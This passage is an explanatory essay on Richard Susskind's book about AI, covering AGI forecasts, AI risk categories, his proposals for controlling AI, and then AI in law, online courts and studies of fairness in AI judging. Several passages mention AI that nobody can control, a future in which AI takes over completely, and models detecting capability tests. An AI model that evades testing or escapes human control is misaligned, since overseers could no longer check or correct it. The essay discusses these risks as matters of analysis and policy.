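| RAND Europe | Most economically useful cognitive work | Plausibly 2030–2040, or earlier |
| Patel | The best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median estimate 2040 |

The dates in the table are for different milestones. Patel sets a higher standard than Susskind but expects AI to meet it by the start of Susskind's window. Earlier in 2026, Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, and the speed of AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. Erdil's median falls five years after the window ends, but Erdil also gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before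 2029. Susskind's window therefore looks reasonable for planning in late 2026, but AGI could arrive before or after it, and an organisation that starts preparing in 2030 could be too late.

### Seven categories of risk

Susskind told Marr that AI presents a "mountain range of threats", and the book sorts them into seven categories. Existential risks threaten human survival, for example through an AI that nobody can control. Risks of catastrophe involve large-scale death and destruction short of extinction, such as the AI-assisted bioterrorism mentioned in the book's notes. Political risks concern power, democracy and freedom, and Publishers Weekly highlights the possibility of "relentless surveillance". Socio-economic risks include unemployment. *Controlling AI is the great challenge of our age* (Gibb, 2025) reports that Susskind expects driverless cars to have "colossal consequences" for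 a tenth of the labour force.

Unreliability covers errors, such as a chatbot's invented facts. Reliance is the danger of depending on AI too much, and Susskind cites E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", in which people have a machine do everything for them and die when it breaks down. The risk of inaction is the harm from not using AI, as when a patient dies of a disease that an available program would have caught.

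These categories overlap because they sort risks by different criteria. "Existential" and "catastrophic" describe how bad the harm is, "political" and "socio-economic" describe what it damages, and the other three describe how it comes about. An unreliable system that controls a power grid could belong to several of them. Reviewers also classify bias differently, with LLRX's reviewer putting it under socio-economic risk and Mlčáková putting it under unreliability. As a checklist, the scheme has the clear merit of including inaction as a risk, so anyone who wants to delay a technology has to consider what would be lost by waiting.

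Susskind proposes comparing risks by how likely they are, how severe they would be and when they might occur. He takes some unlikely dangers seriously because they would be so severe. Gibb reports that he considers threats to humanity from AI weapons or accidents possible but unlikely, yet calls people who dismiss talk of existential risk "either disingenuous or plain daft". Expected deaths support his view, since a one in a thousand chance of killing eight billion people has the same expected death toll as the certain death of eight million. But the three measures don't settle how to trade off a remote chance of extinction against the nearly certain, smaller losses from delay, because that depends on how much extra weight people give to an irreversible loss.

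By 2026 Susskind sounded more worried. At Axiom's event he said nuclear technology was the closest analogy to AI, because earlier enabling technologies such as the internet had posed no existential risks.

### Controlling AI

Mlčáková describes four proposals by Susskind for controlling AI. He wants people from many disciplines to work on the problem. They should decide what they want from AI first, then find the most effective way to get it. He also wants them to reason as if AI could already compete fully with humans, and he wants developers to build ethics, regulation and limits into the systems themselves.

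His model for the first proposal is the Oxford Internet Institute, which The JC (2025) reports he helped set up in 2001. He told Marr that the effort should be on the scale of the Apollo programme and include economists, sociologists and lawyers, because technologists are likely to have little experience of ethics or lawmaking. At Axiom's event he compared the last proposal, which is the most technical, to solitaire on a phone, where a player cannot put a red four under a red five.

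The comparison works for rules that a programmer can state exactly. A bank can block every payment above a certain sum, whatever a model recommends. A rule against deceiving customers is much harder to build in, since a language model's behaviour comes from training and no line of code corresponds to honesty. Developers can train a model to be honest and test whether it is, but to know that the rule is built in, they have to look at how the model works.

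Susskind also warns about bad regulation. The dangers Mlčáková lists include rushing to regulate, using the word "regulation" loosely, drawing rules too narrowly or too broadly, and limiting debate to what is technically possible now. Cross connects the last danger to process-thinking, because a process-thinker studies mechanisms and can only study those that exist today. A law written around them becomes outdated when engineers find another way to get the same result.

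The EU's AI Act, for example, uses a measure of process in an article that the book's notes cite. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. If developers learn to train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, that model could fall below the threshold. A rule based on outcomes might instead apply to any model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon.

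However, a regulator can count the calculations used to train a model before it is finished, whereas finding dangerous abilities requires tests, which the model may detect. The Act uses both approaches, since the European Commission can also designate models for their capabilities and can change the threshold. A lawmaker who judges AI by its results, but looks only at the harms that chatbots cause this year, will still miss next year's. The mistake Susskind describes has more to do with technological myopia than with an interest in how things work.

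### Why it matters that nobody understands AI

Susskind's account of AI's risks conflicts with his account of its capabilities. When he discusses what AI can do, he says that results are of paramount concern and treats the demand for explanations as a confusion. But in a passage Morrison quotes, he also writes that "we already don't fully understand how our most advanced AI systems work", and he expects us to understand them even less in the future. LLRX's reviewer notes that he quotes the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram to the same effect, and the JC's reviewer mentions the experts' ignorance alongside Susskind's increasing worry about the future. If how AI works hardly matters, it's not obvious why anyone should worry about failing to understand it.

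The two positions are compatible if they answer different questions. People who live below a dam can see that it has held for thirty years, but to know whether it will hold at an untested water level, they need to know what is inside it. The same goes for AI, so even someone who cares only about outcomes has a reason to study process.

This reconciliation creates a difficulty for Susskind, because it makes questions about process more important as AI becomes more capable and the consequences of a surprise grow. Susskind argues in part two of the book that process-thinkers tend to miss the point, so a reader might not expect to need them in part four.

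### The four futures and Abbate's criticism

The last chapter, "The Great Schism", is about a split between biological and artificial intelligence. Mlčáková lists four possible futures. AI could take over completely. Humans could merge with it. The two could work together while remaining physically separate, with AI as the dominant partner. Or humans could shut AI down, which Susskind doesn't think feasible. He then asks whether people should defend the primacy of humans or of AI, and ends by urging them to support AI while protecting future human beings and what is beautiful on Earth.

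None of the four is a future in which humans remain in charge of very capable machines. Susskind may think such an arrangement couldn't last once machines far surpass people. But many people who want AI to be safe hope for that future, and leaving it out makes the choice look narrower than it may be.

Janet Abbate, a historian of computing, makes a broader complaint in "How not to think of AI", a 2026 review in the journal *Metascience*. Naughton (2026), a Cambridge professor who writes about technology, quotes its closing paragraph in *Abbate on Susskind on AI*. There Abbate calls the book "full of contradictions". In Abbate's view, Susskind both distrusts and admires the technology industry, and he knows AI's shortcomings but is uncritical of its promise to "save humanity". Abbate adds that he "leaves little room for human agency", because he never asks readers to imagine AI designed differently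 or controlled by anyone other than giant corporations. According to Abbate, the only human oversight he seriously considers is regulation, and he is deeply ambivalent about it. Naughton endorses the review and calls the book a "glib survey".

The charge of contradiction is easier to answer. A person can admire what engineers have built and distrust their judgement about its effects, and Susskind gives a reason for the distrust: technology leaders are often "too vested" to speak objectively. In a passage quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, he attributes the hope that AI will rescue humanity to "some AI enthusiasts". He isn't wholly detached from that hope, though, since he describes the challenge of the age as "saving humanity with and from AI", which expresses both hope and fear without contradiction.

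Abbate's point about agency is harder to dismiss. Susskind does propose more than regulation, since building limits into systems means designing them differently. In the interview with Marr he also called the concentration of AI in a few companies "a fundamental risk" and asked how to redistribute the wealth it creates. But how to share a company's gains is a different question from whether the company should control the technology. None of the four proposals Mlčáková reports includes, for example, public ownership or a say for the workers and patients on whom others will use AI. The agency Susskind offers people is mostly to decide together, through law, how to respond to technology that others are building.

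### A decade to decide

Susskind guesses that humanity has "at least a decade" to decide what it wants and act on it through national and international law. A decade from the book's publication in March 2025 ends in 2035, the last year in his window for AGI's arrival. If AGI arrived in 2030, half of that decade would still remain.

Governments had begun planning for advanced AI before the book appeared. The UK government published *AI 2030 Scenarios Report HTML (Annex C)* (2024) to help policymakers prepare for uncertainty about what advanced models will be able to do and who will own them. RAND Europe wants the president of the European Commission to order an AGI preparedness report as authoritative as Mario Draghi's report on Europe's economy. Yet at Axiom's event in 2026, Susskind still thought governments were "sleepwalking".

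By December 2026 there had been more action, but mostly without binding rules for AGI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six American companies had voluntarily committed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The US government also forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models in June, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), and the company restored them on July 1. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, came closest to the decision Susskind wants when he called on November 30 for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to pursue that agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, three years before Susskind's window opens.

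## What outcome-thinking means for lawyers and courts

Susskind applied outcome-thinking to professional work well before he applied it to AGI. In his 2018 British Academy essay, he uses the remark to the neurosurgeons to introduce a general argument that clients want "the outcomes we bring" rather than the professionals themselves. He expects non-invasive treatments to take over, so that in about fifty years people will marvel that surgeons ever cut heads open. He notes that fifty million Americans were already using online tools for their tax returns, and that few seemed to miss their tax advisers. Litigants likewise want their disputes ended "fairly and with finality" and don't particularly want a court. He expects clients to switch once a new method delivers such results reliably and more cheaply or conveniently.

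### Forecasting job losses task by task

Many forecasts of AI's effect on jobs divide an occupation into tasks, estimate which ones a machine could do and treat the rest as safe. Susskind calls this "deeply flawed" because it assumes that the work will keep its present form. In 2018 he agreed that machines were "light years" from appearing as advocates before a judge. But in the online courts he describes, the parties submit evidence and arguments electronically, and a human judge sends back a decision. These courts have no closing speeches, so a machine's inability to give one makes no difference.

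Suppose a barrister spends 60 percent of the week on hearings and 40 percent on written work that a machine could do. A task-by-task forecast would put 40 percent of the job at risk. But if the barrister's cases move to an online court, the hearings, which the forecast treated as safe, disappear first, even without any advance in AI.

The example shows that a list of tasks can mislead, but it doesn't show that such lists always understate the losses, as Susskind suggests they do. People in an online case still need someone to write their arguments, and a cheaper court may attract disputes that nobody would have brought before.

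Susskind developed the idea in *Online Courts and the Future of Justice* (2019), a plan for resolving disputes digitally, with human judges only as a last resort, as Botsford notes. Covid-19 soon forced many courts to work remotely. In The Practice's *What Carries Over?* (2020), David Wilkins of Harvard Law School called the book prescient because remote courts were only a theory when it came out. But lawyers still make speeches in video hearings, so these hearings keep much of the process that Susskind wanted to replace.

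### Not-us thinking

Lawyers often accept that AI will transform accountancy or medicine, but not law. Susskind calls it "not-us thinking" when professionals make this exception for their own work. In a June 2025 American Arbitration Association podcast, *The Systems Will Change Before the Mindsets Do*, he says that he and his son found it in all eight professions they studied for their 2015 book. People in each profession saw far more scope for AI in other professions than in their own. They can't all be right, but we can't tell from this pattern which of them are wrong.

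Susskind admits that he wrote *How to Think About AI* without using AI, partly because using it felt like "cheating", and he puts this down to his irrational side. He argues that the courts are different because everyone needs a good way of resolving disputes, whereas readers can take or leave a book.

Botsford reports Susskind's view that professionals can't imagine AI going beyond automation, which means doing existing tasks by machine. Susskind adds innovation, which reaches the same result in a new way, and elimination, which removes the problem that made the work necessary. His example of elimination is the horse manure that covered city streets in the 1890s. Nobody invented a machine to clear it, because cars replaced the horses.

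In law, automation might mean a language model that drafts a lease in minutes. Innovation might be an online service that settles a dispute over a faulty camera without a courtroom. Elimination would mean avoiding the dispute. According to Axiom, the legal services company that hosted Susskind's June 2026 talk in London, he imagined AI agents searching a company's data for early signs of trouble, such as a potential wrongful dismissal. He compares this to a fence at the top of a cliff, and most existing legal technology to a faster ambulance at the bottom.

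Whether something counts as innovation or elimination depends on how we describe the result. Susskind says chief executives want their lawyers to keep them out of trouble. If that is the result they want, preventing a lawsuit is a new way of achieving it. It also matters who wants the result. Employees may welcome software that stops an unfair dismissal but dislike that it reads their messages to do so.

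### John Flood and the trusted adviser

John Flood, a professor of law and society at Griffith University in Australia, wrote a reply to the 2018 essay. He accepts that professions have plenty wrong with them and that attention to outcomes can help, as checklists have reduced mistakes in medicine. But he argues that professions also carry values and a culture that attract people to them, and that measuring everything takes the joy out of the work.

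Susskind's essay contains an answer to this in Adam Smith's principle that producers' interests matter only so far as they serve consumers. That is a fair reply to a lawyer who just enjoys the job, but clients would also suffer if the work became so dreary that good people avoided it.

Flood's other argument, which is harder to answer, is that in a way trusted advisers don't deliver outcomes, because they offer interpretations and ideas that the client would not have had. Someone going through a divorce, for instance, may arrive determined to keep the house and leave having decided that it isn't worth the fight. Susskind thinks that insisting on such an adviser confuses means with ends, but this client is still working out what the ends are. A machine might be good at such conversations, but nobody could test it by checking whether clients got what they first asked for.

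A solicitor raised a related objection at a conference in Northern Ireland in 2022, telling Susskind that clients in a crisis want human empathy, not a robot. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Warning*, Susskind replied that it was a mistake to assume future robots would work the way past lawyers did. His reply addresses doubts about what machines can do but not the solicitor's point about what clients want.

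### Fair procedure and AI judges

Susskind conceded in 2018 that some ways of working might be valuable in themselves, though he didn't generally accept the courtroom as an example. But courts are a difficult case for outcome-thinking because the two sides in a lawsuit want opposite results, whereas a patient and a surgeon want the same one. A court therefore needs a procedure that the loser can accept. Susskind himself includes the word "fairly" when he describes what litigants want.

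Legal philosophers have argued that procedure matters for its own sake. Lon Fuller thought adjudication is distinctive because the people affected take part by presenting evidence and reasoned argument. Jeremy Waldron holds that this respects them as people with their own view of how the law applies to them. On either account, a machine that reached the right verdict without hearing from them would omit an important part of adjudication.

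In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) tested public opinion. In September 2020 they gave 1,710 Americans one of three stories about a man who wants a refund for a $2,500 camera, asks for bail on a drugs charge or awaits sentence for manslaughter. He always loses. The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether people could follow the reasoning. They described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent. In the algorithm's hearing, the man spoke to a computer that transcribed his words.

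Participants rated the procedure's fairness from 1 to 7. The algorithm scored lower, and the gap was not clearly larger for the prison sentence than for the camera. In March 2021 the researchers repeated the experiment with 5,086 people, using only the bail story. The table shows how each change affected the average rating.

| Change | First experiment | Second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithm instead of a human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
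| Hearing instead of none | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| Reasoning that people can follow | +0.305 | +0.295 |

In the second experiment, a hearing and clear reasoning together raised fairness ratings by about 0.58 points, almost exactly as much as using an algorithm lowered them. Participants therefore considered an algorithm with both about as fair as a human with neither, but they considered a human with both fairer.

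Chen and colleagues also estimated why people preferred the human. Doubts about the algorithm's accuracy accounted for 29 percent of the gap, doubts about its thoroughness for 27 percent, and the feeling that John had no voice for only 2 percent. The estimate depends on a strong assumption that the data can't confirm. If it is roughly right, it supports Susskind's argument, because a machine with a better record could win over people who mainly doubt its accuracy.

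Accuracy is hard to measure in sentencing, however, because nobody knows the correct sentence. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) used the judges' average sentence as a benchmark and found that every language model it tested came closer to this average than the judges did. That is good evidence of consistency, which is part of fairness. But a program that returned the judges' average would get a perfect score, even if the judges as a group were too harsh.

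The experiments with John Smith predate ChatGPT, but newer studies also find that people distrust AI judges that decide alone. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) showed 264 people a legal decision and varied who they said had made it. Participants rated it less fair when they thought an AI had made it, but rated a joint decision by a human and an AI much like a human one. Henning and Langenbach (2024) found in *Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap* that giving people reasons specific to their case largely closed the gap in perceived fairness. In *Psychological features of dispute content and public acceptance of AI*, Fujita and Watamura found in two studies in Japan that acceptance also depends on the kind of dispute.

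The largest of the newer studies, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), gives a reason not to rely on such ratings. Its two experiments involved 7,651 people. In some cases, a human judge consulted an algorithm's recommendation but kept the final say. This removed the gap even when the judge barely reviewed the recommendation, except among Black liberals, for whom the gap only narrowed. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed process look legitimate. An outcome-thinker who judged a system by public satisfaction would have no reason to object to such oversight.

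Susskind responds to people who want AI judges to be transparent by saying that human judges often give "ostensible reasons" for a decision, which may not be their real ones. That is probably true, but a stated reason also gives the loser something to appeal against. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) counts the right to challenge a judgment among the safeguards of a fair trial. An AI judge could preserve this right by giving written reasons for decisions that a human court could overturn, without anyone having to understand its internal workings.

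Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, suggested something close to this in November 2026. Hilborne (2026), in *Sales*, reports that he thought AI might make first decisions in fields such as planning or welfare, subject to review by a human court, and that he saw low-value civil disputes as another place to experiment. He called serious criminal cases "a very different matter". Rose (2026), in *Susskind*, reports that Susskind now also thinks criminal law might be different, because society may regard human involvement as "intrinsically important". This gives him a possible example of the kind he struggled to find in 2018.

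### Training the people who check AI

The legal profession may struggle to meet Susskind's condition that a new method be sustainable. As Sales points out, junior lawyers learn by reading fifty cases and coming to see which ones matter, or by drafting a note that someone more experienced criticises in detail. A firm that gives this work to AI saves money now but may have few experts in ten years. Courts could then require a human to check every AI judgment even though nobody was learning how to do it. Sales suggests training a smaller group of lawyers much more intensively, partly without AI.

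Susskind's forecast implies that the shortage might not matter. He expects most systems to need no human supervision by the early 2030s, and thinks a human in the loop would more likely make their work worse. If he is right, Sales's firms will have spent money on training they didn't need. If he is wrong and they have acted on his forecast, they will be short of people who can spot the errors. Training new ones takes years, so Sales's plan looks like sensible insurance.

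Sir Geoffrey Vos, a senior English judge quoted in Rozenberg's *Lawyers to survive AI*, expects machines to inform or provide the level of damages in personal injury claims within 15 or 20 years. But he thinks human judges will remain crucial to developing legal principles as society changes. Susskind thinks machines can handle the uncertainty for which people use judgment, and he compares asking whether they have judgment to asking "whether submarines can swim". His argument works for uncertainty about facts or about what a court will probably decide. But a judge with a new kind of case may be uncertain about what the rule should be, and past cases alone can't settle that.

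### Clients who can't check the result

Susskind concedes that clients may not know what they need, but he uses this partly in AI's favour, since people who don't know what technology can do won't think to ask for it. The same ignorance also makes it hard for them to judge the result. Someone who writes an invalid will with a chatbot may never find out, because the mistake comes to light only after they die.

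Invented court cases are a more common problem. In June 2025 the High Court in London criticised lawyers in two lawsuits for citing cases that didn't exist. In one, 18 of the 45 citations were to non-existent cases. The client had done the research himself, partly with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking it.

Vos says that clients now come to lawyers to confirm what AI has told them. Law Gazette published a similar account from Lawpath, a company that struggled to sell a legal service with no human involved but succeeded once it added advice from lawyers. Lawpath has an interest in promoting that mixture, but it had tried to sell the cheaper version first. Its experience counts against the idea that clients care only about the result, unless reassurance is part of the result.

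Susskind is more persuasive about people who can't afford a lawyer. Bridget McCormack, who hosts the podcast and was chief justice of Michigan, says that the state's courts handled three to four million cases a year and that most people in civil disputes had no lawyer. For them, the alternative to an AI adviser is often no advice. Susskind is careful not to say that any advice is better than none, and a confident wrong answer about a deadline could be worse. Legal Futures' *Susskind ends time as LCJ’s tech adviser as he predicts AI future* quotes the head of the Legal Services Board, a regulator in England, as saying that there are "not enough lawyers to go round" and that AI could cut costs drastically.

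It is less clear whether AI is helping such people. Jones (2026), in *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"*, reports on a review that found that the justice system measures AI's efficiency but not whether it helps people deal with their legal problems. That should alarm an outcome-thinker. One party can also use AI to produce in minutes a document that takes everyone else days to read. Lee's *Will AI Replace Lawyers?* discusses a ChatGPT skeleton argument, meant to be a brief outline of a case, that ran to 300 pages.

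### Susskind's forecasts for the profession

In his June 2026 talk, Susskind predicted that for two or three years AI would mainly make lawyers more efficient and reduce the need for some junior work. In the 2030s, he expects it to let people who aren't lawyers do legal work for themselves. He had also predicted two or three years of modest change in June 2025, so that period now ends a year later, but he still expects the bigger change in the 2030s. His forecast for reliable systems has slipped slightly, from 2030 in the podcast to "the early 2030s" in the new edition of his book *The Future of Law*, as described by Rose.

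Some of Susskind's older predictions look doubtful. In 2017 he said the legal world would change more in twenty years than in the past two centuries, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *The robots are taking over, and the legal profession is not immune* (2017). Yet in 2025 he said that legal technology's first 65 years had been about automation, and he expects mostly more automation until nearly 2030. Almost all of the change would then have to happen in the last few years of the period. In 2022 he predicted a decade of "redeployment, not unemployment", but by June 2026 he was saying that law firms were already taking on fewer graduates and warning that white-collar jobs could disappear.

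A reader commenting on Botsford's review disputes another prediction, which the reader attributes to *Tomorrow's Lawyers* (2013), that many people entering law for the money would earn much less than they hoped. The reader says, without giving figures, that pay for junior lawyers at corporate firms has kept soaring. Another reader replies that it now takes longer to become a partner.

Susskind has also been too cautious, since he says generative AI arrived far sooner than he expected. He explains why the profession lags behind the technology by saying that adoption is slower and less predictable than invention. That is plausible for lawyers, who he says adopt technology more slowly than any other profession he has studied except the clergy. But it means that slow change in law firms can't count as evidence against his predictions until well into the 2030s.

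Early signs of the innovation Susskind wants have appeared. In *Rise of the machines*, Cox (2026) describes new AI-powered law firms that aim to challenge the traditional model. McCormack now runs the American Arbitration Association, which was building a dispute resolution service around AI in 2025. She says lawyers tell her that nobody will want it, while business owners ask how soon she can finish it. She has a service to promote, so the number of those owners who use it when they have a dispute will be better evidence of demand.

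Susskind advises lawyers to build the systems that will replace their old work rather than compete with AI. This is reasonable advice for the next few years, but he also asks people to plan for AGI between 2030 and 2035, and a machine that matched humans at every cognitive task could build those systems too. He says only that the work of building them will last "for some time at least". A lawyer who expects to be safe as a builder of AI systems may also be engaging in not-us thinking.
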